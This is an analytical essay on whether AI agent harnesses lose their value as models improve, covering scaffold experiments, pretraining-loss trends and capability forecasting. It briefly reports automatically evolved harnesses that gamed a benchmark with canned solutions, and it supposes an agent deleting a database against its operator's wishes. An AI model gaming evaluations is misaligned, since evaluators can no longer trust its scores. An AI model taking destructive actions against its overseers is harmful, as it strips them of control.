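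The premise that later models lose old weaknesses therefore holds up well for step-by-step reasoning and for compressing a history, and fairly well for planning. But this improvement is not guaranteed, because what a model learns inside a harness may be useful mainly in that harness.

### Information that no model contains

Some add-ons correct particular weaknesses. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a method for automatically building harnesses for software security work. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised the weaker Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, because it contained general repair procedures that the weaker model lacked. The same harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points.

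Other add-ons supply information that no amount of training could put into the weights. In *To Scaffold or Not to Scaffold*, a company blog post, Komesarook (2026) imagines a model with unlimited context and reasoning good enough to solve any problem in one pass. It could check thousands of pages of financial statements for consistency without agents or orchestration. But it could not know how a negotiation will end, or which of two web pages customers will prefer, because that information doesn't exist until someone acts. The model would still need software to take the action, wait and return the result. It would also need software to find out a shop's current stock, a patient's latest blood test results or the outcome of running a program.

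Permissions have to stay outside the model for a different reason. A company may want to stop an agent from deleting a database even when the model concludes that deletion is right. McAteer, who expects models to absorb most of the harness, makes an exception for permissions, because they would no longer restrict a model that controlled them. *The Answer to the Harness Question* (2026) divides harnesses along similar lines, into context about what the user wants and instructions for how to get it, and assigns the "how" to the model.

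A defender of the absorption argument can reply that access to the outside world requires very little code. Lee describes a harness of about 600 lines that controls a web browser and that the agent can edit as it works. When the function for uploading files was missing, the agent wrote one. A company that sells carefully designed connections to outside tools could therefore lose its advantage even if its customers still need access as much as before.

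The reply is right about the code, but the objection still holds for the access itself. A better model may even gain more from a fresh test result or a private record, because it can make better use of it. Benchmarks rarely show this value, since even the plain harness in a comparison usually has the same files and can run the same programs. The access raises both scores, so it cancels out of the difference between them.

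### Harnesses that a model of the same size cannot learn

The premise that models lose their weaknesses assumes that training can teach a model to do what the harness did. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) shows that this can be impossible for a model of limited size that reasons only briefly.

The first experiment used tiny models of 0.68 million weights that solved Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box through a maze. A harness ran each model inside a search program. The researchers then trained a student model of the same size on transcripts of the search and tested it without the harness. The student performed well below the model with the harness, even with more transcripts or longer training.

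In a larger experiment, Qwen3-1.7B alone solved about 31% of competition mathematics problems. A harness that made 85 calls, with later calls combining solutions from earlier ones, raised this to 43.6%. A student model trained to write out the whole process in one response levelled off near 36%. Changing more of its weights in training gained only about 2 points.

The theorem concerns whether any route leads from one town to another on a map of N towns joined by one-way roads. The model in the harness only has to determine whether a road runs directly between two towns in a given direction, which it can look up. The harness keeps a list of the towns it has reached and queries the model about the roads out of each. It needs at most N² lookups, or a million for 1,000 towns, and always gets the right answer. The student receives the whole map and has to determine whether a route exists without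 the harness.

The proof compares the student with an electronic circuit. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a circuit of fixed depth can do the same calculation. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. Route-finding is one of the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems that a certain kind of idealised computer can solve with very little memory. If any problem in NL lies outside TC⁰, route-finding does too, and no student of this kind can answer correctly for every map.

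A little reasoning doesn't rescue the student. Suppose it may write c × log₂ n tokens, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant, and each token is one of k symbols. The number of different texts it could write is

k^(c × log₂ n) = n^(c × log₂ k),

which grows only as a fixed power of n. A circuit could therefore check every possible text at once, without becoming much deeper, so the student's short reasoning adds nothing that the circuit lacks.

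The result depends on several assumptions:

- NL is not contained in TC⁰, which is a widely believed conjecture and not a theorem.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the maps get larger.
- The reasoning stays very short. With c = 10, an input of a million symbols allows about 200 tokens.
- The student has to be right on every map. It could fail this standard and still do well on most of the maps that people care about.

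Later general models often escape these limits, because developers make them larger and train them to reason for much longer. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, students with more weights closed the gap on Sokoban. On their 20-step arithmetic task, a model that had learned to write out at least 19 steps matched one that worked inside a search harness. In mathematics, a 4-billion-weight student outscored the 1.7-billion-weight model with its harness, though a larger model would probably have scored higher even without the transcripts.

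The theorem is therefore only a weak objection to the claim that the next generation of models will absorb the gains. It does show that the new model needs more weights or more tokens to carry out the search that the harness previously organised, so the computation moves into the model and the user still pays for it. A small model with a tight token limit, such as one that runs on a phone, might never be able to carry out a demanding search without a harness.

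It is also hard to train a model to do long searches. Gai and colleagues tried the same tree of calls on QED-Nano, a small model specialised in mathematical proofs. They found no clear gain with up to seven calls. They did find one with 40, but the transcript would have been more than five times as long as the context window they considered for training.

### Harder tasks and new weaknesses

An add-on helps little once the model makes no mistakes for it to correct, but people rarely keep giving a better model the same tasks. Repeated sampling and product harnesses can both still help on harder tasks after they have nearly stopped helping on easier ones.

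One harness at Anthropic needed fewer parts as Claude models improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit, so the harness periodically stopped it and started a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so an engineer removed the restarts. The harness also divided each project into "sprints" that each added one feature, and the engineer removed those with Opus 4.6. The engineer kept the planner because, without it, the coding agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features.

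The engineer could not tell in advance which parts of the harness were still needed. A first attempt at radical cuts failed to match the original's results, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. According to the engineer, every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own".

A defender of absorption can point out that the restarts did not become useful again on harder projects. The add-on that helps with a new task is often a different one, so the developer of the old one has still lost its value. That is a fair point for anyone deciding whether to spend months on a particular piece of software, but it doesn't show that add-ons as a group will matter less, since someone can build a new one for each new weakness. Lee advises developers to treat a harness as something that lasts about 90 days and to organise the code so that old parts are easy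 to delete. This advice fits a future in which harnesses are regularly replaced better than one in which they disappear.

A new add-on probably helps more on narrow tasks. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt judged that harnesses had improved general autonomous software engineering extremely little, but had done better in specific areas, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. He expected RL with a few general-purpose tools to give most of the benefit of an elaborate harness, at least until AI systems were writing large numbers of harnesses themselves. Another participant in the discussion objected that, after roughly two weeks of work, the search company Perplexity had come close to OpenAI's Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring about 21% against 27%. Two weeks is too little time for much training, so most of the result probably came from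 the harness.

Greenblatt's condition matters more now that AI systems do write harnesses. With *Reinforcement Building*, a few hundred training episodes are enough to fit a harness to a new model. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from a harness built for it and 24.5 from the one built for Muse-Glimmer-30B. If fitting a harness takes so little training, it matters less that each one is useful only for a short time.

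However, large gains from automatic design need careful checking. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides such gains into overfitting, extra inference compute and improvement that carries over to other tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 89% of the gain. Some of the evolved harnesses contained ready-made solutions that exploited how the benchmark generated its questions, and the most extreme no longer called the model. Testing on held-out types of task did not expose the problem, because the solutions worked on those too.

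### When the older or smaller model is still cheaper

An add-on can be worthwhile even if a new model later makes it unnecessary. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a post by an AI agent called Foma, reports an experiment by Naresh Jain in which two models built the same web service ten times with a harness and ten times without. The harness supplied formal specifications with examples and made the agent repeatedly check its work against them. A separate set of 178 tests then determined whether each attempt had succeeded.

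| Model | Harness | Successful attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | No | 10 of 10 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 10 of 10 | $2.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 3 of 10 | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 10 of 10 | $0.27 |

The harness used 10.5 times as many tokens with the stronger model, Sol, and did not measurably improve its test results. It made Luna, a cheap model, as reliable as Sol for a third less money. Even without the harness, Luna's failed attempts passed about 95% of the checks and mostly got details wrong, such as which error code to return after a timeout. The experiment covers a single task with an unusually detailed brief, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 70%.

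The same pattern appeared earlier in the medical results. On the 1,273 questions in MedQA, GPT-4o with Medprompt reached about 92% accuracy for roughly $50, while o1-preview with a vote over five runs reached 96% for about $500. Without the vote, o1-preview was still cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. So Medprompt kept its value only when used with a newer, cheaper model than GPT-4 Turbo.

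Falling prices limit this objection. Komesarook cites an estimate by the investment firm a16z that the cost of equivalent performance falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a tenfold price advantage lasts one year, and the advantage of Luna with its harness lasts about two months. This assumes that the cheaper system does not improve. If the same harness also works with the next small model, the system can regain its advantage. The objection is therefore strongest for people who keep using small models, for instance to run them on their own machines. *Fragments* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, gives this as a reason to keep working on harnesses and adds that they reduce token use, though Jain's results with Sol show that they do not always do so.

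Komesarook points to two demands on time that don't fall with the price of tokens: the time people spend reviewing an agent's decisions, and the time an agent spends waiting for a build to finish or a market to open. As inference gets cheaper, an add-on that uses extra tokens to save someone's attention becomes more worthwhile, regardless of its effect on accuracy.

### The case for improving the whole system

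Some researchers think developers won't have to choose between improving the model and improving what surrounds it. TechTalks' *Why the future of agentic AI is all about the harness* reports on a UC Berkeley paper which argues that "system scaling" is the next major bottleneck for agents. For example, a larger context window lets a model read more, but irrelevant text can still make its answers worse, so something has to select what goes in. Stored notes also go out of date, and an agent that relies on last week's notes about how a program is organised may break it if someone reorganised it yesterday. However good the model is, it needs access to the current files to check its notes against them.

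This is a proposal about where to put effort, and it doesn't measure the gains for better systems. A stronger model could also take over much of the selecting and checking. Some experimental evidence does support treating the two together. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training a Qwen model with 30 billion weights in several harnesses on one domain and testing it on another. Good training results did not carry over with every harness, but one that kept long inputs outside the model's context and delegated parts of the task generalised better than the others, and better than the same model trained without a harness. That harness helped the model learn something that carried over, which is the opposite of what Sutton's lesson would suggest about hand-built structure.

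Lee's own list of what will last is close to this view. It includes training and evaluation data, tasks, and the environments in which models are trained. Several of these are evaluation tools that count as add-ons. Developers need them to produce the next model, and often need a harness for the training runs too. When such training succeeds, the new model scores higher without the harness and the harness's measured uplift falls, even though the harness helped produce the improvement.

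## Base-model progress and what forecasts should assume

How long an add-on keeps its advantage depends on how fast new models improve. Outsiders usually see only finished products, whose performance reflects pretraining, RL and longer reasoning together. In November 2026, OpenAI published measurements of its base models alone. These models improved little between 2023 and late 2025, then rapidly in 2026.

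### What pretraining loss measures

A base model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. Take the probability the model gave to each token that did come next, take its negative natural logarithm, and average the results:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th correct token and N is the number of tokens. L is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

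*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen code from the company's own projects. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that modern AI's many other methods mostly exploit intelligence that comes from pretraining, and he wants developers to use the loss as a common measure of progress.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and METR's range is roughly 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

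A fall of 0.022 means that the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rises by about 2%, compared with about 17% for a fall of 0.156.

### Why OpenAI stopped scaling pretraining, and what happened next

The flat years were partly the result of developers' choices. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made spending on post-training much more effective. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

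OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too many experiments and too much training data while Anthropic's models were ahead in coding. OpenAI instead put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model and released it as GPT-5 in August 2025.

Epoch AI expected the pattern to reverse, predicting that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months, so it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and further growth would need bigger budgets.

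Base models did start to improve again. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The improvement began with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 was far better than GPT-4 or GPT-5.2. The prediction about compute is harder to check, because OpenAI published the losses but not the compute behind them.

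Better data could explain some of the improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold in California's law, so the proportions may differ for leading models.

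The new pace may also be temporary. LessWrong user gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described its model from around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. On this view, much of the fall in loss comes from catching up after that delay.

A rough calculation makes this plausible. At 0.156 a year, the loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November. Averaged over those nine months and the two years before them, the decline is about 0.04 a year, or up to 0.06 if the loss was also falling slowly during those two years. OpenAI's underlying pace would then have needed to be only two to three times its earlier average, instead of seven times.

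Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so their loss levels can't be compared.

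### Why a lower loss may not mean better work

METR found no matching acceleration in early 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, or in its own index. If loss determined how well a model works, these general measures of capability should have risen faster too.

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a task succeeds. A fall of 0.156 in loss makes a typical ten-token passage 4.8 times as likely. That could matter a great deal for the key line of a proof but hardly at all for a standard file header.

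Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their ECI scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to RL. At the pace since 2024, about 15 points a year, that difference is nearly a year and a half of progress. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale RL greatly improved Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss.

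Three METR researchers have suggested an explanation for the missing break. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and both indexes let models write many. Scores could have risen while the loss was flat because models got better at using tokens, and a slowdown in that improvement could now be hiding the gains from pretraining. METR describes the idea as a hypothesis in an unfinished research note.

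Part of the break could also be an artefact. OpenAI's test set is small, and Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Newer models may train on more code, so a test on code could overstate their improvement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that.

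Researchers can use open models to check how much progress happens outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the base-model loss of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a line predicting each model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of that pace did not depend on lower loss. The result was about the same for code, web text and other material, which makes the worry about code less serious, at least for open models.

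Most of this 52% probably comes from general RL and longer reasoning, which are part of the released model, so it is not the share of progress that came from add-ons. Some may come from distillation, since developers of open models can train on the output of stronger ones. Forecasters should therefore treat base-model loss as one input to the progress of general models, and measure that progress by their performance on tasks.

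### A research benchmark with a fixed coding agent

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested twenty models from 2023 to 2026, each on the same eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a coding agent, an add-on that was the same for every model, wrote and ran the code. A run ended after 40 hours of use of an H100, a common AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

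Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the baseline. A model that reached the expert's score with half the experimental compute received a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since then.

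The final scores show a less dramatic change, with no break in trend and a doubling time of 14.6 months. The two results are compatible because research runs usually make quick progress at first and then slow down. Where the curve is nearly flat, a slightly better model passes the expert's score much earlier without finishing much higher. Compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness, since a small improvement in performance can count as a large gain where the curve is nearly flat.

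The coding agent never changed, so it can't explain the faster trend. The improvement came from the model in the researcher's role, but it could be due to pretraining, RL or more reasoning about each experiment. TasteVal doesn't measure how much the coding agent helps. That would require also running old and new models with a weaker or stronger coding agent. A model that designs better experiments might benefit more from a good coding agent, or it might rely on it less.

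### Three assumptions about an add-on

A forecaster including an add-on can assume that it multiplies every model's effective compute by the same factor, that the factor grows, or that later models absorb the gain. These assumptions lead to quite different forecasts.

In the invented example below, general models improve by 10 points a year on a scale where 10 points equal a tenfold increase in effective compute. An add-on introduced in year 1 is worth 5 points, equivalent to about 3.2 times the effective compute. In later years, its gain either stays at 5 points, grows by 2 points a year, or shrinks to 3, 1 and finally 0.

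| Year | General model alone | With constant gain | With growing gain | With absorbed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 120 | 125 | 127 | 123 |
| 3 | 130 | 135 | 139 | 131 |
| 4 | 140 | 145 | 151 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 155 | 163 | 150 |

With a constant gain, the trend jumps once and then rises by 10 points a year as before. A growing gain steepens the trend to 12 points a year, as if effective compute grew about 16-fold each year instead of 10-fold. With an absorbed gain, the score rises quickly in the first year, then by only 8, 8 and 9 points a year until the system is back on the original trend line.

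Year 1 is the same in all three cases. A forecaster who extended the 15-point rise from year 0 to year 1 would predict 175 points in year 5, which is too high in every case. In the absorption case, someone who began measuring in year 1 would conclude that progress had slowed, even though general models were improving as fast as before.

Reasoning models show how hard it is in practice to tell a one-time jump in capability from a faster rate of improvement. They are general models rather than add-ons, but they are the best-documented case of a new method changing the trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of comments, argues that the rate of improvement of OpenAI's best models roughly doubled in 2024 and stayed there, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, when it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning, and the rate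 of progress at the frontier did not double twice.

Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone did not fit. There are too few models to tell how much of the rise was a jump. Epoch AI adds that heavier RL, more inference compute and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months in 2024, so the timing can't show which mattered most.

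The best assumption about add-ons depends more on the task than on the type of add-on. Absorption is a reasonable default for work that models already do reliably, since elaborate harnesses once added 10 to 14 points on bug reports but later added almost nothing on average. For the longest tasks that current models can attempt, a constant gain is a safer central assumption, because harnesses still help there. Larger token budgets seem to help newer models more than older ones on some long tasks, which would justify a growing gain as a high scenario. But the evidence covers only a few model generations, and the effect of assuming growth compounds. By year 5 in the example, that assumption puts the system 8 points above the constant case and 13 above the absorbed one.

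A forecast about add-ons in general also needs to account for new add-ons replacing old ones. If models make each harness unnecessary within a year, but developers keep building new ones that add 5 points, the combined trend looks the same as if one harness gave a constant gain.

Absorption can also contribute to the progress of general models. In DCAS, for example, training on transcripts from a planning harness raised a model's score even when it was tested without the plan. If such training produces part of the 10 points a year, fewer new harnesses would eventually slow the progress of general models too. A forecast that simply subtracted the add-on's contribution would then be wrong.

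### Lead times when general models improve faster

When base models improve faster, new models overtake an older model with an add-on sooner, whether or not the add-on's uplift changes. The add-on's lead time in years is t = ln G / ln r, where G is its compute-equivalent gain and r is the factor by which effective compute grows each year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from a threefold add-on | Lead from a tenfold add-on |
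|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 25 months |
| 10 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 30 times | 4 months | 8 months |
| 100 times | 3 months | 6 months |

Putting the new pace of pretraining loss straight into this formula would overstate how quickly the add-on's lead shrinks, because general capabilities have not accelerated nearly as much as the loss, and the add-on competes with finished models, not base models. If every tenfold increase in effective compute lowered the loss by the same amount, a loss that fell seven times as fast would make ln r seven times as large, and a one-year lead would shrink to about seven weeks.

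Capability scores are a better guide. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026, a pace of about 15 points a year. An add-on worth 5 points would give a lead of about four months at that pace. The lead would have lasted seven and a half months at the 8 points a year typical before reasoning models.

### How published forecasts treat add-ons

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, counted add-ons as a separate source of progress in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He projected that training compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year. He called the third source "unhobbling", meaning the removal of limits that stop a model from using abilities it already has. It includes learning from human feedback, chain-of-thought reasoning, tools and scaffolds. He thought the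 gains from unhobbling were roughly as large as those from compute or algorithmic efficiency, but hard to express in the same unit.

Much of that list is now part of general models, as the absorption argument predicts. The unhobbling metaphor fits a series of one-time gains better than permanently faster progress, because each limit can be removed only once. Continued growth from unhobbling requires new limits to remove, such as those that appear when models take on longer tasks.

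Pimpale and colleagues instead made separate forecasts for simple harnesses and for the best agents. Their forecast of the gap between the two seems to have been wrong, but a single combined trend would have hidden the error.

Many current forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon, which combines base-model and peripheral gains. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR has to run the model as an agent to measure this, so each result depends on the harness and token budget as well as the model. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds expected harness gains counts some of those gains twice.

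Extending the trend also assumes that the factors driving it will continue at the same combined rate. If horizons grew mainly because developers used more and more tokens, growth would slow when the cost became too high. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that this is not the main explanation. A commenter suggested checking whether the cost of a run more than doubles each time the horizon doubles.

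A harness that doubles the horizon gives a lead of one doubling time, which is seven months if horizons double every seven months and four if they double every four. A harness that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time.

Such a constant gain would be hard to detect in METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as they vary between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Forecasters can therefore be fairly confident about the trend's slope, if the trend continues, but much less confident about its level, which is what a constant gain would change.

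The newest results are the least certain. METR (2026) explained in March that its tasks are becoming too easy for the best models, so the results depend more on choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. Such a correction can change the slope of the trend, which could be mistaken for a change in uplift. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

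Errors in forecasting the main trend can also outweigh any adjustment for add-ons. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR researcher published forecasts for software engineering on 14 January 2026 and by the following month judged them much too conservative. A separate estimate of harness gains might not have helped, because the forecasts underestimated the performance of the whole system.

Evaluators could separate base-model progress from peripheral gains by running each new model twice, once with the previous year's harness and token budget and once in the best current setup. Also running the previous year's model in the current setup would show whether the new model gains more or less from it than the older one does.
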